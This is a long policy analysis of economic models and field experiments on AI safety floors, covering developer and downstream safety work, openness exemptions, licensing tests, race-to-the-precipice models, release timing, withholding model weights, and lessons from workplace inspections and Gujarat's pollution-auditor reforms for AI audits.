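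Each unit of safety work costs an agency the same but prevents less harm as the total grows, so the agency has a target total beyond which more work would cost more than it saved. If the target is 10 units and the developer has done 4, the agency adds 6. A floor of 8 on the finished product changes nothing, while a floor of 12 makes the agency add 8 and leaves the developer's work at 4. Tsoy proves that a floor below the target has no effect, and that a floor above it never reduces the developer's work.

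A floor on the developer alone improves safety less in Tsoy's model than in Laufer and colleagues' model. If the law makes the developer do 7 units of safety work instead of 4, each agency cuts its own work from 6 to 3, and the total stays at 10. Only a requirement above 10 makes the product safer. A lower requirement may still save money, since the developer does once what every agency would otherwise do for itself. If AI companies behave like this, a law that binds only developers could change who does the safety work without changing the risk.

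The models may disagree about whether a floor backfires because they assume different responses from the downstream firm. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, the firm adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, so a developer that cuts corners makes the finished product less safe and loses revenue. A floor removes that penalty by making the downstream firm cover the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, the agencies cover shortfalls even without a floor, so a floor below their target gives the developer no new opportunity to cut corners.

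This is correct as long as the downstream firm does some of the safety work, but it fails when the developer does all of it. Suppose a product of safety s earns 2s − s², which the two firms split evenly, and adding a unit of safety costs the developer 0.1 and the downstream firm 0.6. Without a floor, the downstream firm would top up safety only to 0.4, so the developer provides 0.9 itself and earns 0.405. If the downstream firm must bring the product up to a floor of 0.6, the developer can do nothing and earn 0.42. Safety then falls by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, even though the downstream firm tops up to a target.

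The timing of the bargain also matters. Laufer and colleagues found that bargaining over the revenue split does not prevent backfiring, but the firms in their model agree on the split before either invests. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fee afterwards, so an agency that has to do more of the safety work pays less for access.

That change stops the backfiring in the original example. Suppose the two firms keep the costs that Laufer and colleagues gave them, but agree on a fixed fee after the developer has invested, with equal bargaining power. The downstream firm now keeps all the extra revenue from its own work, so it adds 0.5 to safety. The developer still adds 0.25, which brings the total to 0.75, and no floor below that level backfires. If the developer left slightly more work to the downstream firm, the fee would fall by at least as much as the developer saved. Such a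 fee also prevents backfiring in the example where the developer did all the work.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its lack of both downstream competition and a detailed bargaining process. These examples support the point about bargaining without relying on competition.

In practice, the effect of a safety floor depends largely on whether a developer that neglects safety has to charge less. Both models assume that the downstream firm can see how much safety work the developer has done. In the Fast Company Middle East article, Laufer notes that a company building a medical product cannot easily identify flaws it inherits from the underlying model. If customers cannot detect such flaws, the developer can leave the safety work to others without having to lower its fee. A floor therefore seems most likely to backfire where customers cannot test the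 model they are buying or have agreed on a price in advance.

Tsoy considers only lesser errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows, and leaves out catastrophic risk, which limits how far the reassuring result extends. A developer's safety target depends on how much its errors hurt the developer itself. If nearly all the harm fell on outsiders, the target would be close to zero, and almost any floor would demand more work than the developer would choose to do. The floor could then make a real difference to safety, but firms would see it mainly as a cost. The commitment device of Laufer and colleagues would also lose its appeal, because it makes firms richer only if customers pay for the extra safety.

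### Strict floors, new entrants and open models

Tsoy warns that strict safety floors cut the profits of both the developer and its customers. If profits fall too far, customers may refuse to use the model and the developer may leave the market.

Some customers might switch to an open-weight model. In Tsoy's model, they would then get no further safety work from a developer and would have to reach their target of 10 by themselves. If a law had forced the developer up to 15, customers who switched would lose that gain, but they would end up less safe than before the law only if the developer had already been doing more than 10 by choice.

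Floors can also affect who enters the market. *Safety versus Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) models an incumbent that risks its reputation if its AI is not safe enough, and a newcomer that faces less of this pressure. The newcomer can concentrate more on performance, so it may need much less data than the incumbent to compete. Applying the same floor to both would reduce this advantage and help entrench the incumbent. Exempting newcomers would preserve competition, but some of it would come from less safe models.

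Exemptions for open models create a similar choice. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) says the EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, unless their developers charge for them. In the paper's model, a developer chooses how open to be on a scale from 0 to 1. Greater openness reduces revenue from selling access and raises spending on documentation and release, but it improves the developer's reputation and makes its AI model easier for others to adapt. A developer that stays below the legal threshold for openness must pay a compliance cost.

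Qiu and colleagues found that the effect of such a rule depends on how good the model already is. Suppose the developer gets half the revenue from a closed model, an open model brings it a reputational benefit of the same proportion, and running costs are 10% of revenue. Under their formulas, a weak model with a performance of 0.2 earns its developer 0.125 if fully open and 0.08 if closed. The developer would open it even without an exemption, so the exemption leaves a gap in the law's coverage but doesn't cause the release.

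The developer of a strong model, with a performance of 1, earns 0.40 if the model is closed and loses 0.275 if it is fully open. It would therefore never open the model completely to avoid compliance costs. If those costs passed 0.40, it would not release the model. But if the law counted a model as open at 0.3 on the openness scale, the developer could qualify and still earn 0.17, so it would do this if complying as a closed developer cost more than 0.23. A loose definition of openness combined with an expensive safety floor can therefore lead developers of strong models to make them more open to escape the rule. The analysis does not include safety, so it can't show how much harm would follow.

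Partial openness can also lead early downstream firms to hold back improvements so that they can outcompete later ones, Qiu and colleagues report, citing *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* by Xu and colleagues. Performance can then suffer enough to leave developers, downstream firms and consumers all worse off than with a fully closed model.

### Licenses that careless firms decline

All these models assume that the regulator can tell whether a product meets the floor. In practice, a regulator may see only how an AI model behaves on a limited number of tests, while the provider knows much more. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, asked when a regulator in this position could write license terms that every compliant provider would accept and every noncompliant one would decline. Each provider pays an entry fee, and its license caps its earnings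 according to its test results. Providers that expect to do badly stay out because they would not recover the fee.

Suppose the law allows harmful answers in at most 2% of cases. Entry costs 1, and the license lets a provider earn 7.54 if its model passes 100 randomly chosen tests, but nothing if it fails any of them. A provider with a 2% failure rate has a chance of 0.98^100, or about 13%, of passing them all, so it expects to earn 1, which only covers the cost of entry. A provider with a 0.5% failure rate expects to earn about 4.6, while one with a 5% rate expects about 0.04 and stays out, so the license deters the less safe provider without the regulator having to look inside either model.

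The careful provider in this example would still fail at least one test 39% of the time and lose its fee. A large company could absorb the loss, but a small one might stay out even though its model was safe. The scheme also requires providers to know their own failure rates. It would do little about rare catastrophes, because a model that causes a catastrophe once in a million uses would almost always pass 100 tests.

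Singh and colleagues prove that such a license exists only if no mixture of failing models can pass. (The exact condition is that the set of failing test distributions must be closed and convex.) A checklist often fails this condition. Suppose a model must give harmful answers less than 10% of the time on both medical and cybersecurity questions. One model has rates of 2% on medical questions and 14% on cybersecurity questions, and another has the reverse, so both fail. A provider that picks between them at random for each question has a rate of 8% on both subjects and passes without improving either model. If the regulator designs the license to keep this provider out, it must also turn away a provider whose single model has a rate of 8% on both, because the two providers have the same test results.

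The two providers may be equally safe against ordinary errors, since their users face these errors at the same average rate. But someone seeking help with a cyberattack could keep asking the mixed service until the weaker model answered.

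## Models of a floor in a race between AI developers

Developers can also weaken each other's safety when they race to build the same capability first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes their model as a game in which each developer chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Lower safety improves its chance of winning. A disaster leaves every developer with nothing, so a developer that cuts safety gets the full benefit of better odds while its rivals share the danger. The rivals then cut their own safety to catch up.

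Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 1, which the winner receives only if no disaster follows. Each chooses a level of safety, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Each has a 50% chance of winning when they are equally safe, and gains one percentage point for every 0.01 its safety is below its rival's. If both choose full safety, each expects 0.5. If one drops to 0.75, it wins 75% of the time and avoids disaster in 75% of those cases, so it expects 0.56. Its rival then cuts safety too, and they stop when both have reached 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%, so each now expects 0.25.

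A legal floor of 0.8 on both developers would lower the risk from 50% to 20% and raise each one's expected prize to 0.4. If the floor covered only one of them, the other would choose a safety level of 0.65 and win 65% of the time. This is a form of leakage, because the less safe developer now wins more often. Total risk would still fall to about 30%, partly because the uncovered developer can stay ahead with a higher safety level than the 0.5 it would choose without a floor. If it stayed at 0.5, the risk would be 44%.

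The example assumes that developers consider a rival's win no better than a disaster. If each valued a rival's safe win half as much as its own, neither would cut safety at all.

### A floor on safety and a limit on speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three developers. It covers a "takeoff period" from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and each developer divides its computing among customers (45%), research into stronger models (50%) and safety research (5%).

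The hazard, or rate of catastrophe, comes from having a powerful model in use, which adds danger every month, and from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. A slower developer therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge lowers the risk more than the longer exposure raises it.

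A developer will accept another month of delay only if the delay removes enough hazard. Gan sums hazard over time, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule delayed all three developers together, they would accept an extra month that removed 0.0025, just enough to offset the cost of waiting for their profits. A developer that slows down alone removes only a third as much hazard, so it would need three times that, or 0.0075. It would also fall behind in the competition for customers, where a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds by 2.5, and this raises the requirement by another 0.075. The total, 0.0825, is 33 times what the developers would require under a common rule.

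The table compares floors on safety research with limits on capability research. Where Gan does not report the length of the takeoff period, the table gives the length calculated from Gan's formula.

| Rule for all three developers | Safety share | Capability research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Safety floor of 10% | 10% | 58.9% | 17 months | 67.5% |
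| Safety floor of 25% | 25% | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| Research set at 10% | 5% | 10% | 28 months | 52% |
| Research set at 5% | 5% | 5% | 33 months | 40% |
| Research set at the developers' joint optimum | 5% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, a 25% safety floor lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. Under Gan's formulas, the chance would fall to about 46% if developers kept capability research at 50%, but they race faster, which cancels about a quarter of that reduction. With the same safety share and a common rule on research speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

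That last comparison makes safety floors look weaker than they are, because the common rule also cuts capability research to less than 2% of computing. Limiting capability research to 10% of computing does about as much good as the 25% safety floor. Gan also leaves out the revenue that developers earn from customers during the takeoff period, so developers in the model lose nothing by taking computing away from customers, and under the 25% floor they leave customers with none. Real developers would have to give up sales to race faster, so they would probably cancel less of the floor's benefit.

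The 75% is a scenario input, not an estimate of the actual risk. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan refits the calculation to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the best common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%. The gap between racing and coordination then shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and a racing developer requires 6.9 times as much hazard reduction as a common rule would, down from 33 times. Gan reports the effect of a safety floor only for the 75% case.

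At the lower figure, the commercial prize for speed also explains less of the racing. If the risk is 75%, removing the prize closes 91% of the gap, even if each developer still ignores how its speed affects the others. If the risk is 25%, removing it closes 69%. These shares depend on which of the two causes Gan removes first. Averaging over both orders attributes 65% of the gap to the prize at the higher risk and 44% at the lower. If the risk is below about 12%, developers would devote more than half their computing to research even without the prize. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, although Gan notes that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than the overall risk.

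Gan applies the analysis to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord's controls and audits set no limit on speed, so each company would gain as much as before from moving faster. Audits could reduce danger by increasing safety work, but Gan does not model how well they would do so. Turning the accord into law would make its controls binding without slowing the race. The same reasoning applies to the American state acts, since none limits how much computing a developer uses for capability research.

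### Partial coverage and the number of developers

In Gan's model of three AI developers, when one cuts research to 0.06% of its computing, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three make the same cut. One developer's restraint thus achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. That is not far below the developer's one-third share of the industry, though Gan stresses how far it falls short of the common rule. The proportion is similar under milder limits, at 28% when one developer limits research to 5% of its computing and 30% when it limits it to 10%.

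A voluntary pledge of this kind would be hard to keep, because the restrained developer would always gain by speeding up again. A law could hold it to the limit, but the uncovered developers might either slow down or speed up in response. Gan finds that after a small cut in speed by one developer, the others slow down slightly if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the rest of a developer's value, where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is worth less. The threshold is three times the rest of a developer's value with three developers and 15 times with five, so partial coverage is more likely to cause leakage in a race with more developers.

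Having more developers can also make the race itself more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can perform a wide range of tasks at or above human level. In their model, spreading the same total resources over more firms increases the share that goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. In the baseline of Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four.

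On these results, the entrenchment that critics fear could make AI safer. A floor that drove out one of three racing developers might reduce the risk even if the other two did no more safety work, while exempting newcomers could add to the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves, and the entry of a cautious public developer can each help in some conditions. These models leave out the higher prices that customers may pay when fewer firms compete, so entrenchment could still do harm.

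### When developers can slow down without a law

Developers may restrain themselves if each expects the others to do the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle, but beyond that point a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can "pace" by advancing only as fast as safety research does, or race at full speed.

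If the hazard beyond the safe level is constant, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

lower cutoff: (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff: (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If α is 50% a year, β is 30% a year and g is one half, the cutoffs for the yearly hazard are 10% and 25%. Below 10%, an agreement to pace cannot last, because either firm would gain by racing, whatever its rival did. Between 10% and 25%, either racing or pacing can last. Above 25%, pacing can still last but endless racing cannot, because the leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

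A law would work most easily in the middle range, where both firms would earn more by pacing but neither can bring that about alone. A floor that held them to the safe pace could make both better off, much like the commitment device that Laufer and colleagues described for a developer and its downstream firm. Below the lower cutoff, regulators would have to enforce the pace against both firms' wishes. They might still have good reason to, because the firms consider their own lost profits but not the harm to everyone else.

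Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. If the firms in the example also discount future profits at 30% a year and the hazard is 15%, pacing lasts only if progress stays hidden for less than about 22 months. At a hazard of 11%, the limit is four months. A disclosure rule could therefore slow a race without setting any level of safety, if it revealed the capabilities of unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could do this.

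More transparency does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they stop and that learn of each other's decisions after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. They are certain to do so if each thinks the other is too likely never to stop. At intermediate levels of trust, shortening the delay can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm would rather wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped. A law that required both to stop would remove the reason to wait. When several outcomes are possible, theory cannot predict which one firms would reach, although experimenters have studied how volunteers behave in a simpler race.

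### A floor on quality at release

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms deciding when to release an AI system that improves with development time. The first to release wins most of the market, and low-quality systems harm the public. In Qi's numerical example, the first firm gets 70% of customers, and competition to be first brings release forward to time 0.38, when the system has reached 32% of its maximum quality. The best release time for society is 2.64, when the system has reached 93%.

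A floor at 93% quality achieves the best outcome because neither firm can release sooner and neither wants to wait longer. A tax equal to the harm would move release only to 0.78, because each firm would still want to be first. The floor's success depends partly on Qi's assumptions that better models are safer and that the regulator can measure quality. In Gan's analysis, more capable models are more dangerous, so a capability test would be the wrong standard. Qi also notes that firms might release earlier in countries without the floor.

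Qi argues that a mandatory delay between announcement and release would make models worse. Firms would have to stop improving a model once they announced it. Qi reasons that they would announce earlier to keep the same release date, so a delay of 0.19 would lower quality from 32% to 17%.

Qi's equations do not support this conclusion. The delay reduces the payoffs from going first and from going second by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the point at which a firm prefers to go first. Firms would still announce at 0.38, and the public would get a model of the same quality 0.19 later. Qi accepts that a delay would raise the model's quality if firms could keep improving it while they waited.

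### Who is delayed when a model is withheld

Some floors might lead a developer to keep a model's weights private. Gan's analysis suggests a possible drawback, because ideal open publication would end the race. If every developer shared its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace the best common rule would set. But real releases come late, leave out private research, and reach people who would misuse them.

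*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines how a developer's decision to withhold a model affects attackers and defenders. Both can look for a substitute, such as another developer's open-weight model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organized criminals, can also steal weights or train a model on a stronger model's outputs. Defenders, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software, often lack those options.

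If a group finds substitutes for a withheld model at a constant rate λ per year, the share that has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders have a substitute after one year. Releasing the model at the start would have given everyone in both groups access, so withholding it leaves 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders without a model at that point. This does not show that release is better, because opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get a comparable model, would gain almost the full benefit of a release.

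Restriction looks better when adversaries are slow to find substitutes. If adversaries found them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, then without release 82% of adversaries would still lack access after a year, but only 22% of defenders would. Restriction can also be better when adversaries are faster, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defense. With rates of 2 for adversaries and 0.5 for defenders, release adds more capability to adversaries if each of them gets five times as much use from the model as each defender does. Widespread opportunistic misuse strengthens the case for restriction, as does the chance of a severe loss that recalling the weights could not reverse.

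With Commey's baseline values, the best policy is a temporary restriction in which selected defenders get the model first and the developer releases the weights with safeguards after 1.72 years. Under Commey's formula, this gives a typical selected defender a 72% chance of putting protection in place before a sophisticated adversary finds a substitute. If defenders were much slower and adversaries much faster, with rates of 0.5 and 4, a one-year head start would give that defender only an 11% chance.

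Commey also compared the policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanently keeping the model under the developer's control was the best policy in 18% of them. That share was 2.5% in the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% in the quarter with the most. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 8% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones.

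If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding a model cannot delay that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. In Commey's analysis, withholding is still worthwhile if the opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses it prevents outweigh the protection and other benefits of release.

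## Controlled experiments on racing, inspection and auditing

It is hard to impose a safety floor on half of the world's AI developers and compare them with the rest, so experimenters have instead studied volunteers in a simulated race, and firms in other fields that were randomly assigned different inspections or auditors.

### Volunteers in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to act as a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of game money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine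 on average, and the players did not know which round would be the last. Whoever had gone furthest won another 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices put only the player's own earnings at risk, and only if that player won or tied. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance. The table compares what these rules imply for a nine-round race with what the volunteers did from the second round onward.

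| Maximum risk | Each player's expected earnings if both always choose Safe | If both always choose Unsafe | A player's expected earnings from one Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

A single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it leaves that rival with only 8.6 units, so the temptation to choose Unsafe is strong even at the highest risk. In the 10% group, the pair also earns slightly more when both always choose Unsafe, so the choice was not collectively harmful.

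Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that the 90% group would play Safe more often than the 60% group, and that a player's appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how often that player chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. They recruited 471 people and used 338 in the main analysis, excluding most of the others because they timed out or failed a comprehension test.

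The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players did choose Unsafe more often. This comparison is weak because the groups played on different dates and differed in makeup. South Africans were 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. The difference is not statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to copy each other. If a rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player chose it next were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The regression they had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, produced an estimate less than half as large as a comparable regression did, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Each choice also depends on everything earlier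 in the race, so these figures do not isolate the effect of a rival's move.

The evidence that players took more risk when they fell behind is weaker, although the paper's title refers to this finding. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 34% higher for each step they were behind. This result is barely significant, and only in the regression that includes the player's first choice. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

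Fernández Domingos and Han did not test a floor, but the rules of their game show how a careful player would respond to one that bound only the rival. The unrestricted player needs one Unsafe choice to win, and in the 60% and 90% groups any further Unsafe choice loses more through added risk than it gains. With just one, the winner's chance of a setback would be about 7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group, compared with about 33% and 51% at the volunteers' actual rate of Unsafe play. The copying pattern also suggests that the unrestricted player would take less risk, since the rival would never make an Unsafe choice to copy.

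Real races could go differently. People may respond differently to a rival who has to be safe than to one who chooses to be, and any two players not covered by the rule could still copy each other. The covered player would lose every race and would have a reason to escape the rule, but the game gave them no way to do so. A setback also didn't harm the rival or the public, whereas a disaster in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model harms everyone. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that unsafe choices spread between competitors, which supports covering all of them, but it doesn't show how much leakage a partial floor would cause.

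### Random safety inspections

Evidence from real firms is stronger on whether enforcing a safety floor changes behavior. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) described the results in testimony to Congress under the same title.

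Levine and colleagues found that inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and that the improvement lasted at least five years. They took their figures from workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous. Judging an AI law by the number of incidents developers report would have the same problem.

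The inspections did no detectable damage to business. By 2006, 4.4% of inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

| Outcome at inspected firms | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

A large loss of jobs is therefore unlikely, although the data are consistent with a fall in sales of several percent. If inspections had pushed much work to competitors, employment should have fallen. But those competitors had to follow the same safety rules and might be inspected themselves, so the study provides little evidence on whether work would move to firms the rules don't cover.

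The study also measures the effect of enforcing existing rules, not the effect of having them. Levine argues that the results are still evidence about the rules, because if the rules had been costly and useless, inspections would have raised costs without preventing injuries. This is reasonable for rules that firms had been neglecting, but the comparison cannot show the costs or benefits of rules that firms would have followed without a visit, or any effect that the threat of inspection had on every firm.

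A larger federal trial at first found a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces in the United States, according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded it. Each inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4%, or 0.8 injuries, over roughly four years, at an average cost to the agency of $3,400. The result narrowly missed statistical significance, but the estimate is conservative because about a quarter of the comparison workplaces were later inspected too. The trial again found no effect on sales, jobs or business survival.

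In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), the same researchers, Johnson, Levine and Toffel, later reported a larger effect. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most.

Choosing the right firms mattered even more in an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to increase inspections at a random group of factories. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, the experiment covered 960 plants, and the 481 in the treatment group were due about three inspections a year. The treatment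 more than doubled the number of visits, but compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

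An AI regulator could visit every large frontier developer each year because there are so few. It would need to choose more carefully which smaller developers to visit, and it can do that only if it has some idea who is building dangerous models.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat also requires highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether these auditors would report more honestly if the plants no longer chose or paid them.

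The ordinary system's rules barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw the certification of any auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around $800. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants and changed four things for about half of them:

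- The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Independent engineers measured the same pollutants again after a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more, with fees ranging from about $700 to $1,050.

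Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. When engineers checked, they found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly for the plants in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

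About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the comparison group, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues had other evidence that those extreme readings were real.

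Despite the fall in pollution, the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The cleanup came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties once the audits were accurate. The regulator rarely used those penalties against plants slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of its actions against readings over ten times the limit were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities.

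This pattern is encouraging for risks that come mostly from the worst offenders, and catastrophic AI risk may be one of them. But about 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the reform did little to change that. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants in the ordinary system were among those that didn't file, so accurate audits may miss the firms that most need them.

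They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period, auditors and the engineers who checked them might begin to collude. It also tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, but reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this payment had its own effect.

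### What this implies for AI audits

Under both the Illinois act and the White House accord, developers will choose their own auditors, as plants did in Gujarat's ordinary system. Illinois requires that auditors have no financial interest in the developer, but they may still want to be hired again the next year. The Gujarat results show that this incentive can greatly distort audit reports when nobody checks them.

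It is unclear whether the pressure would be stronger or weaker in AI. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors may guard their reputations better in a concentrated market, but they add that American experience shows this is not enough without oversight. Large frontier developers are also so few that losing one as a client could cost a specialist auditor much of its income.

A state could copy most of Gujarat's reform by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee on developers. Random assignment every year might be wasteful, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases.

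Gujarat's rechecks are harder to copy for AI. There, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. At an AI developer, a second team could check whether the company ran the tests it promised, repeat them on the same model, or examine how it protects its weights. This would catch invented results and skipped steps. But neither the original auditors nor the second team could establish that the risk of a catastrophe was acceptable, because nobody can yet measure it well. If auditors earned more for agreeing with the second team, both might rely on the same poor test.

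Even accurate audits need to have consequences for the companies audited. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if the likely penalties cost more than the cleanup, and the Gujarat regulator could close a plant. The much smaller fines in the American state acts might not persuade a large developer to delay a valuable model, though published findings could also drive away its customers.

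Auditors may do poor work simply because good work is expensive, even when nobody bribes or pressures them. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models AI auditors who choose whether to invest in better ways of detecting unsafe behavior. Companies can see which auditors have invested, but the government cannot. In the cases of most interest, companies behave safely only when their auditor is good.

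Suppose that a good auditor spends 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a poor auditor spends nothing and catches none. If the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught, a good auditor deters companies from being unsafe. It then earns no bounty and loses 1, while a poor auditor breaks even. Auditors therefore stop paying for good auditing, and the companies become unsafe again.

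Bova and colleagues propose paying every auditor and taking the payment back if the auditor misses a violation. A payment of 1.2 makes good auditing the better choice. A good auditor whose companies behave safely keeps the full payment, for a net gain of 0.2, while a poor auditor loses the payment and gains nothing because its companies behave unsafely.

This works less well if companies are unsafe no matter who audits them. Even a good auditor would then miss some violations, and under the paper's formula it would keep the payment only 36% of the time. Investing would be worthwhile only if the payment were above about 2.8. Bova and colleagues warn that payments this high could also lead auditors to slow down companies with low-risk products.

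The Gujarat reform resembled this proposal, since auditors received a fee whatever they found and earned less if they were inaccurate. The research team used rechecks to identify inaccurate auditors. In the AI model, the government has to find missed violations by monitoring incidents, which could work for frequent, visible failures. For a catastrophe, it would discover that an auditor had missed something only after the harm was done, so in practice the payment would have to depend on lesser failures that can be detected sooner, such as a skipped test or a security lapse.

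## Quality, exit and concentration under floors in other industries

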